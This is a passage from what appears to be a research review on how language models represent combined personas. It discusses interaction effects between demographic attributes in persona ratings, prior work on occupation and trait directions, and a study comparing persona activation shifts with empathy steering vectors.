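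Rahul and colleagues applied it to questionnaire ratings of 10,000 invented Indian personas with six attributes, none of them occupation. In 13 open models, it flagged an average of 3.0% of pairs, most consistently certain combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. The other 97% may not be exactly additive, since the strict threshold can miss small interactions. The study measured ratings of people described in the prompt, not the activations of a model playing them. The same analysis would work on activations, and would avoid the interactions that can arise just from rounding ratings to a few answer categories.

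No study appears to have measured combined personas directly, although some have done parts of the work. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted occupations without crossing them with traits, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues injected occupations and demographic attributes without measuring joint directions. Fuentes and Mueller combined stated jobs with demographic groups but read only an expertise score for the user.

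*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) comes close to crossing occupation with a trait. It compares the activation shifts caused by persona prompts, including a psychotherapist and an engineer, with vectors for three components of empathy. The space spanned by the empathy vectors contained only 2.6% to 3.1% of the personas' average squared shift. An empathetic engineer persona would therefore need an occupational part that the empathy vectors do not supply. The crossed experiment would measure whether that part stays the same when the engineer becomes empathetic.
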